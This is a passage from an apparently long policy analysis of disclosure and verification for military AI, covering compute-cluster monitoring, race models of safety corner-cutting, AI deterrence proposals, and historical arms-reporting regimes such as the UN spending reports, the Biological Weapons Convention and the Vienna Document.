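Some technologies have a much worse trade-off than others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain the difference by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. If they use it widely, inspectors who look closely will see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

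| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: best prospects for a deal | Warships: states can watch from outside or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: states accept close inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: worst prospects |

Nuclear fuel production is a dual-use technology that can still be open to inspection. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but an inspector who sees the whole plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

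The superpowers failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which belong in the worst group. In the late 1970s the Soviets kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans said they would never use the Shuttle that way but struggled to find a way to prove it.

Most military AI is probably hard to inspect without exposing secrets. A program that steers an armed drone may share most of its code with one that steers a delivery drone, and an inspector who studied the code closely enough to tell them apart might learn how to fool both. The armed forces may also use parts of that code in missiles and reconnaissance aircraft, so the inspection could expose weaknesses in those too. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to defeat attempts to limit military AI, and suggest that states instead try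 to agree on how they use it.

The clusters of chips that train the largest models are a partial exception:

| | Large training cluster | Software inside a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Usually, from its buildings, cooling and power supply | No |
| Can they tell what it is for? | Rarely | Rarely |
| What might an inspector learn by accident? | How fast a country can train models, and which sites do security work | How the weapon finds its targets |
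| How quickly can the owner change it? | Months or years for a new site | Minutes |

Daley considers these clusters harder to monitor than missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, but easier than biotechnology, where the same tank might brew beer or grow a biological weapon. Monitoring the clusters would do little to reassure a state mainly worried about autonomous drones, because many useful military programs do not need a huge cluster.

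### Can states monitor the most advanced AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about arms control for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which other countries could see from outside. States could reduce the risk to their secrets by training these models well away from the computers that run AI for their armed forces.

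Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a somewhat different agreement. The United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. They could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

| | Katzke and Futerman | Daley |
|---|---|---|
| What would states monitor? | Attempts to build superintelligence | All training runs above an agreed size |
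| How bad is the trade-off? | Manageable, if military computing is elsewhere | Possibly worse as methods of analysis improve |
| Why would states take part? | Racing endangers the racers themselves | Both want to avoid surprise, and neither expects a lasting lead |
| How good must monitoring be? | Far from perfect | Good enough to give warning in time and to satisfy critics at home |

Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring would be enough because a race could lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 11 per cent likely to hold back too. But the result depends heavily on what a state would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would have to be 67 per cent sure that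 its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of monitoring would help. Daley's doubts about whether the leading country would take part are therefore doubts about how much it would gain by racing alone.

One proposal is to keep training and military computing apart. This would reduce what inspectors see, but it would not fully protect military secrets. The Pentagon already gives its staff commercial AI models, so a foreign inspector at a civilian training site might learn about the weaknesses of a model that American officers use.

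Better technology may not help either. Daley argues that software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer other things from the same data. Over time, harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power consumption, they might show when the next model is due. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with a better system. The monitored state therefore hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians who dislike the agreement then demand stricter checks, which make the monitored state even more nervous.

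Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why this may be hard to fix. Inspection is safer when the inspected country can be sure what the other side has collected, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control". A fixed camera with a known resolution gives more of this assurance than a human inspector, because nobody can control where a person looks or what they remember. AI may give the least, because a state could prove what its software can extract from the data only by revealing how the software works. Vaynman also expects AI to help states watch each other from outside, which would make some agreements easier by removing the need for inspections.

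No country has tried a monitoring agreement of this kind, so Daley's cycle of suspicion is a prediction. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with cameras that all members had approved, offers a little evidence for it. The United States left in 2020, after critics said Russia was using its flights to study American infrastructure.

### Proving a computation without showing it

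The sensor outside the Soviet missile plant let inspectors answer one question without revealing anything else. Researchers hope to use cryptography to do the same for AI.

In Daley's proposal, laboratories and cloud companies would keep records of their chip use that they could not secretly alter. An office run by both governments would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that most rules on large-scale AI, including military limits, raise the same problem of identifying which model, data and code a cluster used. Once inspectors can identify these, they can run whatever test the rule requires.

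In the cryptographic part, the owner of a cluster could turn the full record of a computation into a short digital fingerprint and give the inspector only the fingerprint. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint, so the owner could not rewrite it unnoticed. The inspector would then pick entries at random, and the owner would reveal only those. Checking 300 entries would give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry if one in 100 were false, but almost no chance if only one in a million were.

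Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, developed a method of this type for customers who want to check that a company ran the model they paid for. It relies on different models leaving very different records, so a few samples can expose a substitute. Proving every step instead can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters.

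With trustworthy hardware, a state might use such methods to show that a declared training run stayed below the agreed size, or that the model in service is the same one that passed a test. It could also show that a drone carries the version of a program that inspectors approved, although someone would first have to examine that version. But these methods cannot show that a country has no other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats finding the chips as a separate task from checking what known chips are doing.

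Much of this is untested against a government determined to cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies whether power readings could help expose hidden work in a data centre, and finds that verifiers cannot yet make all the checks this would need. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state. The system would also have to be fast enough to catch a forbidden run before the owner copies the finished model. Scientists spent two decades testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, and Daley does not think there is that much time for AI.

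An independent body could hold the data and report only whether each country had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle. But both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and that the other side's spies could not infiltrate it, which would be difficult after what happened in Iraq.

### Budgets and doctrine

Publishing a budget or a doctrine is much less risky than admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model is about catching a state that breaks a promise not to arm. A state that publishes its AI spending has made no such promise, so it only needs to give its rival enough information to correct an overestimate.

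Many agreements do rely on light measures. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and notes that some depend on states reporting on themselves, which costs far less than frequent inspections. Vaynman argues that states choose self-reporting when they have been cooperating but political changes make them a little less sure of each other. States that expect the other side to cheat usually sign nothing. If they become less certain of this, they may risk an agreement, but only with strong monitoring. On this argument, an exchange of AI budgets would be more natural between countries already on fairly good terms than between the United States and China.

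Even a budget can reveal secrets. The secret Britain protected in 1932 was mostly a list of what it had in its stores. A country that reported buying many thousands of drones but hardly any transport for them would show its enemies that it could not move them quickly. Reporting only a single total would hide this weakness but would also be less informative. Disclosing doctrine carries similar risks. If an army announces that its drones never fire without a person's approval, its enemies have a good reason to jam the radio link between that person and the drones.

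The trade-off gets worse if the rival does not believe the figures. An auditor would need to see contracts to confirm that China had spent $3 billion on military AI, and those contracts would show what the money bought and who made it.

Coe and Vaynman assume that states have already revealed any military information whose release would help them, so that the only secrets left are ones that would be harmful to reveal. That seems too simple for budgets, because officials also keep information secret out of habit or to avoid embarrassment, as Soviet leaders discovered about their own generals in the 1980s. A government that reviewed its unpublished AI figures would probably find some it could release at little risk, such as spending totals from several years ago.

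## When revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous

A disclosure that exposes no military weakness can still do harm if two rivals learn from it that they are nearly level. In a technology race, where states compete to be first with a new capability, the leader may then skip tests to stay ahead, and its rival may skip them to catch up. Richardson's equations leave out this danger because they describe a contest over quantities.

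### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this danger. The paper considers a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, but the same reasoning covers other dangerous technologies that offer the winner a large prize, such as software that could find every missile submarine in an ocean. It would hardly apply to routine software, such as a program that schedules truck repairs.

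With two states, the model has four ingredients:

- **Capability (x)**: how good a state is at building the technology. It can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with equal probability.
- **Safety (s)**: how much care the state takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Performance (x − s)**: capability minus safety, because care takes time and money.
- **Enmity (η)**: how much a state minds losing to its rival, from 0 to 1.

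The state with the higher performance wins and deploys its technology. Its safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one that hurts both states. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η. At η = 0.9, a state values its rival's safe victory at only 0.1, barely more than a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

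If both capabilities are public, the leader has to consider what the state behind it will do. Call the gap in capability Δ and the leader's safety s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and a victory won that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard accepts defeat only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − η)s, which means s ≤ Δ/η

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/η, where Δ is the gap, or 1 if the gap is larger than η. When η is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows complete safety, but a gap of 0.09 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

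A state that knows only its own capability can't respond to the gap. It chooses a safety of x/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong states are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones gamble. Publishing both capabilities can then make the race much safer or much more dangerous, as two examples at η = 0.9 show:

| Capabilities of the two states | Gap | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
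|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 and 2.45 | 0.05 | 0% | 94% |
| 1.00 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 47% | 0% |

The strong, evenly matched states face no risk until they learn each other's capabilities. In the other pair, the leader takes a large, needless risk because it doesn't know how weak its rival is.

### Which effect is larger on average

The average risk depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. When capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to μ, the chance that the gap exceeds some amount *d* is (1 − *d*/μ)². Averaging the leader's risk over all possible gaps gives

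η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

if capabilities are public. If they are private, the average is

(1 + η)²/(3μ²)

provided that μ is at least 1 + η. With μ = 3 and η = 0.9, the risk of disaster is 27 per cent in public and 13 per cent in private. Danger arises more often in public, because 51 per cent of pairs are within 0.9 of each other, while both capabilities fall below 1.9 in only 40 per cent of pairs. It is also worse when it does arise, averaging 53 per cent instead of 33.

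In the model's third case, states don't even know their own capability. A state that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth sη. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it has an even chance of winning, and its technology would then be ε more likely to fail. The two effects balance when s = μ/(2η), so the risk is 1 − μ/(2η), or zero if μ is at least 2η. This is the safest of the three cases, but a defence ministry could hardly arrange it. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to the early state of AI research, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was.

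| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, η = 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| μ = 1.5, η = 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger rises as the teams learn more about each other and about themselves. They note an exception in the last row, where openness makes the race safer because enmity is low and capability matters less relative to risk-taking. Public information is more dangerous when μ exceeds about 1.44 at η = 0.9, or about 2 at η = 0.3.

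More competitors narrow the difference. With five competitors instead of two, at μ = 3 and η = 0.9, the risk is 33 per cent with no information, 46 per cent with private information and 51 per cent with public information.

### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

All these figures assume that the state with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, and a team that is behind may try the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a number they call decisiveness, *m*, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

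e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 50 | 99% |

When *m* is close to zero, neither state gains much by cutting safety, so the race is safe whatever they know about each other. As *m* rises, the race is at first more dangerous when capabilities are private. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capabilities doesn't know that it has already lost, so it keeps taking risks. When capabilities are public, states take fewer risks if one is far ahead, and even evenly matched states can see that skipping tests would gain them little.

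At high decisiveness, the danger to level rivals outweighs this benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and found that public information became the more dangerous once *m* passed 6. At that point, a state level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of complete safety. But when any lead wins, the public and private cases are equally dangerous again at these values, with a 49 per cent risk of disaster in each. The extra danger from openness therefore disappears at very high decisiveness unless μ is larger. (For the limit in which any lead wins, their article prints a condition containing (η + 1)³, but Armstrong's formulas give a square.)

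They also let the loser cause accidents. This fits military AI because both sides are likely to field their systems. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. In the no-information case with the same μ and η, when any lead wins, giving both states' safety equal weight raises the risk from 20 to 56 per cent.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but researchers' confidence is one indication of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take to build. The United States tested one in 1945. The physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although their calculations had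 shown that this was improbable. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

Military AI probably includes races of both kinds. Training a larger version of a familiar model is fairly predictable, so whoever has more chips is likely to finish first. Teaching a swarm of drones to coordinate despite enemy jamming may depend more on a new idea. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against exaggerating how quickly and surely AI would advance, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rapid progress since then has made those forecasts less reassuring and weakened the case for assuming that decisiveness is low.

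### The space race and South Africa's bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, sorted by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

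The missile case is the missile gap. Under the treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had much of the necessary technical ability, did not openly race to build the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to how obviously these countries trailed the leaders, though they also mention the technology that treaty members received and the risk of retaliation against a weapons programme.

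The timing of the space race fits the model. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After Sputnik, he made the delayed American project urgent. An American launch failed in December, but another succeeded in January.

The space race fits the rest of the model less well. A failed launch mainly endangered the country that attempted it, whereas a disaster in the model hurts both sides, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was less risky than many others. Evidence that a country worked faster also isn't proof that it worked less safely. Sputnik also showed Americans that they had underestimated the Soviet Union, and even Richardson's equations predict that a state will do more when it discovers that its rival is stronger than it thought.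 The space race is therefore good evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a close rival, but weaker evidence that safety collapses as a result.

South Africa is a poorer match for the "small gap" case, because no close competitor was racing it to the bomb and the superpowers were far ahead of it. It began pursuing nuclear weapons in secret in 1971, assembled its first in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them all. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, secrecy kept its rivals from responding with weapons of their own and kept the international reaction moderate. But the government kept the program secret mostly to avoid punishment, and this only partly worked, since its refusal of inspections made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

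### Disclosed figures in budget debates

Accurate figures can also increase spending through domestic politics. A general who wants more drones can quote the rival's budget to the finance ministry, and will naturally choose the largest number in it. The US budget request of April 2026 includes $112.5 billion for AI, command networks and autonomous systems. An official in Beijing could cite that number for years, even if Congress approves only a fraction of it.

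In Richardson's equations, disclosure would lower *w*, a state's overestimate, but the argument it caused at home would raise *a*, the strength of the state's reaction. In the earlier example, arms settled at 40 when *w* was 1.5 and *a* was 0.5. They would still settle at 40 if disclosure cut *w* to 1 but the argument at home raised *a* to 0.75.

Sputnik is a fairly close precedent, although the Soviet Union revealed a satellite rather than a budget. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on its space agency. The British crowds who demanded eight battleships in 1909 were also responding to estimates of German shipbuilding that had become public.

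The risk that supporters of military spending will selectively quote a rival's published budget is a weak argument for secrecy. The alleged missile gap was a potent issue in the 1960 US presidential election partly because no reliable public figures existed to refute it. Opponents of military spending can also quote a rival's budget if the number is small. A government that expects selective quotation could publish its actual spending instead of its budget request, and show how much went to logistics and maintenance.

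### A visible lead as a target

A state that cannot win a race may try to stop it by force. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a weaker one's weapons programme. Bas and Coe found that the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. Disclosing a completion date may therefore be more dangerous than disclosing that a project exists.

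In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI. They argued that a state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that rivals would therefore have reason to threaten or carry out sabotage, such as cyberattacks on the project. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), restates the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

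Disclosure could prevent or provoke an attack meant to stop a rival from winning the race. Suppose attacking would do a state 30 units of harm and losing the race would do it 100. If the attack were sure to work, it would make sense once the chance of losing passed 30 per cent. A state that put the chance at 40 per cent might call off its plans after learning that the rival's new data centre mostly runs hospital software. A state that put it at 20 per cent might start planning an attack after learning that the rival was three months from finishing.

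AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that if the United States and China cannot observe each other's most advanced AI work, either could mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it, or miss a real bid for dominance. Supporters of deterrence would add that the threat of sabotage works because of visibility, since a state that knows its rivals are watching may never start such a bid. That depends on the state being unable to hide its work. If it can, the threat of sabotage gives it a strong reason to do so, and its promises of openness become harder to believe.

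### What the models leave out

Both race models describe a single contest with one prize, but armed forces buy many AI systems over many years. Being second to field most of them would be unpleasant rather than ruinous. The models also fix each state's capability and knowledge in advance, so they leave out decisions to disclose, lie or spy. In practice, a state that declines to disclose may still face a well-informed rival, because secrets leak. Soviet espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, and in the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

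Models also differ on whether a race is most dangerous when the rivals are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait and learn before they use a new technology. If the two sides are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety because it has little other hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If there is less enmity or the laggard is weaker, it holds back unless it draws level.

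Over time, states can also reward each other's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If progress is hidden at first, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival responds. When safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for a year, that lead equals six months of work at full speed. At moderate levels of danger, both firms keep holding back only if progress doesn't stay hidden for too long. In that case, revealing capabilities makes the race safer because each side can see that the other is still holding back.

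More transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that a rival will never stop. Faster detection then gives each firm a reason to wait until it sees the other stop. When trust is moderate, a small increase in transparency can therefore make an early stop unsustainable, and only a larger increase makes it sustainable again.

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. The danger of openness depends mainly on whether states can respond to what they see by slowing down together or only by racing harder.

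### Goals and safety practice

Some disclosures reveal little about who is ahead, such as when a state explains which decisions it reserves for humans without showing how well its software performs. If its rival believes it, the disclosure may also reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in both race models regardless of what the states know. At μ = 3, cutting η from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 27 to 16 per cent when capabilities are public and from 13 to 8 per cent when they are private. But statements of goals are the easiest disclosures to fake, so on their own they may not reduce enmity much.

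Information about safety methods, such as how to test whether a drone can tell a bus from a troop carrier, is also fairly harmless to disclose. A rival that uses those methods will probably have fewer accidents. However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that making a technology safer can lead states to deploy it sooner or in riskier forms, which can partly or wholly cancel the benefit.

Announcing how much time a state will spend on testing is riskier. If a leader is 0.3 ahead, with η = 0.9, and publicly commits to complete safety, then in the race where any lead wins, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. Winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. A promise to test for two years is therefore safer when both sides make it and can check it.

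Warnings about specific dangers can also reveal progress, because a laboratory usually has to build a powerful system before it can discover what the system might do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard, which helps others defend against it but may also prompt a competitor to speed up. Voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk if the laboratory's only reason for warning is to reduce accidents, but overly generous outside rewards for warning can reverse this.

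In Ding's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. Letting laboratories also report confidentially to the people who can fix the problem cuts this to 8 per cent, because those with more to lose can report without alerting the competitor. The values are invented and the model concerns companies, but a navy that found a dangerous fault in its targeting software would face a similar choice. It could tell its rival what kind of failure to test for without revealing how well the software works once the fault is fixed.

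## What earlier reporting and inspection systems achieved

Governments have been reporting to one another about their armed forces for half a century, so the case for disclosure can rest on experience rather than models. Systems in which governments only file a yearly form have changed very little. The best evidence of a useful effect comes from New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It combined reports with limits, inspections and satellite surveillance.

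### Military spending reports to the United Nations

In 1980 the UN General Assembly invited all its members to report their military spending every year. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military Expenditure*, the original goal was to help states reduce their budgets, but building trust gradually became the goal instead.

The full form is a large grid whose rows cover personnel, operations, purchases, construction, and research and development, with separate lines for items such as ships, missiles and nuclear warheads. The columns divide the money among the army, navy, air force and other branches. A state can instead fill in a much shorter version or send a single total. The UN publishes what it receives without checking it.

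Neither version has a line for AI or any other software. If the United States used the full form to report the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal, the money would probably be listed under electronics, construction and research, without being identified as AI spending. States can also leave most of the form blank. In the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), Australia lists all A$14.1 billion of its purchases under "other", with nothing on the lines for aircraft, ships or missiles.

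Participation peaked at 81 states, which reported their spending for 2001. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, a review by Wezeman and Wezeman for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that 62 of the UN's 193 members reported for 2022, compared with 30 to 46 in each of the previous five years. The UN's July 2025 list also had 62 reports, but only 23 used the full form. Another eight were "nil" reports, mostly from countries without armed forces, such as Andorra, though the list also shows nil reports from Kuwait and Liberia, which have armed forces.

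Most of the biggest military spenders are missing from recent reporting. Wezeman and Wezeman note that the last US report covered 2015. Russia has sent nothing since 2020 and China nothing since 2021, while Saudi Arabia has never taken part. India, Britain, Ukraine and Poland were also absent from the July 2025 list, although they may have reported later. These eight countries account for about 65 per cent of the world's military spending, based on figures in SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026).

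SIPRI found that states' failure to report their military spending to the UN had nothing to do with whether the information was available or sensitive, since many already publish it at home. The United States publishes far more about its budget than the UN form asks for, so a Chinese analyst loses no information when it doesn't submit the form. When a government does hide its spending, an unverified total would do little to show what it really spends. Nobody has shown that a UN spending report led a defence ministry to lower its estimate of a rival.

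A companion system, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, covers trade in major weapons. Over 110 states took part each year in the early 2000s, but only 41 did in 2021 and 70 in 2023. Wezeman and Wezeman found that the American report for 2022 left out at least 17 combat aircraft that appear in other public records. States may also list weapons they bought from their own factories, but only four did so in 2023. The leading countries develop their own military AI, so a similar register for it would miss most of what matters.

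The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) must privately exchange their military budgets. For 2022, 46 of them (81 per cent) did, compared with 32 per cent at the UN. OSCE members also have a regular forum where one government can ask another about its figures. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) found that transparency measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, but that measures tied to a larger agreement weaken when that agreement collapses.

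### Yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A British draft had included on-site checks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed these checks when they negotiated the final text.

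In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports instead. Six forms now cover laboratories and defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Each government sends its forms to a small UN office in Geneva by 15 April, and the office shares them with the other members. Each state decides whether to make its forms public, and in 2025 about 65 per cent chose not to.

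Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention is probably the closest precedent for reporting on military AI, because biology also has both civilian and military uses. The reports cannot establish whether a fermenter is making vaccine or anthrax. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) records the head of the Geneva office telling delegates that the reports were not a substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance.

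Participation has at least grown, from 17 reports in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). By August 2025, 35 of the treaty's 190 members had never submitted a report, down from 62 five years earlier, after the office trained officials from 145 countries.

Few people read the reports, however. At a workshop in late 2024, the office polled about 60 of the officials who handle them. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. Shearer, Potter and colleagues point out in *BWC confidence-building measures* that no body is responsible for analysing the reports. After interviewing 53 experts, they judged that the reports had not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance. A report can't change a rival's estimate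 if the rival never reads it. In the poll, 77 per cent of the officials thought it would help to discuss the reports together.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union took part in this exchange while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature in April 1972. By its later years the programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

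American openness had not prevented this. President Richard Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States then sent a costly signal by destroying its stocks and converting its facilities. But American agencies also ran a deception operation, in which a double agent told the Soviets that the programme was secretly continuing. The operation stopped in 1971, after the White House learned of it. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected their government's decision. His conclusion is hard to confirm because the relevant Soviet records remain secret.

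Fear of the United States was probably not the only motive for the Soviet biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how far Soviet biology had fallen behind, and how scientists who wanted to work with genetic engineering "played the military card" to get the state to pay for it. In the arms race equations, their ambition belongs in *g*, the part of a build-up that better information about a rival can't reduce.

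Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector rather than a reporting form. The director of one of its main laboratories fled to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. The Soviet government also offered to let American scientists work at the suspected sites to show that nothing there broke the treaty. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

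Gorbachev had also announced a cut of half a million troops in 1988, the textbook example of a costly signal. A state can apparently be honest about one kind of weapon and lie about another, so a country that opens its tank exercises to foreigners may still be hiding a programme for autonomous submarines.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. That September, Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but talks on how to arrange the visits failed between 1993 and 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to visitors. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to describing the programme as purely defensive.

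The US government still doubts that Russia complies with the convention. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it has similar doubts about North Korea and Iran, and that it repeated its complaint that China has failed to disclose information. SIPRI notes that a working group on strengthening the convention ended 2025 in a procedural deadlock and could not formally adopt a report.

### Military exercises in Europe

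During the Cold War, both sides in Europe worried that an army could gather for an exercise and then attack. In 1975, 35 states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act to announce their largest exercises in advance. Later agreements in Stockholm and Vienna lowered the thresholds and added checks:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
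| **Size that requires notice** | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Foreign observers** | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check reports on military units |
| **Yearly information** | None | Calendar of exercises | Calendar, forces, major weapons and budgets |

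The Helsinki rules were weak. In September 1981, when a Soviet invasion of Poland seemed possible, the Soviet Union held a huge military exercise, Zapad-81, near the Polish border. It announced the exercise but not the number of troops, which its neighbours most wanted to know.

The Stockholm rules were much stronger because they included inspections. In August 1987, American officers used them to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. But the talks had made little progress on inspections until Gorbachev's government accepted them in 1986, so this openness resulted from a change in Soviet policy rather than causing it. Armies held fewer and smaller exercises in the late 1980s. The rules may have contributed, since the largest exercises required up to two years' notice, but governments were also saving money as the Cold War ended.

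States later found ways around the Vienna Document without openly breaking it. The document doesn't require advance notice of an exercise if the troops taking part get none. In late February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were taking control of Crimea. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers, while Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. Western governments wanted to tighten the rules, but Russia blocked changes. The Daily Signal quotes a US finding that Russia's selective use of the document caused a "loss of transparency about Russian military activities".

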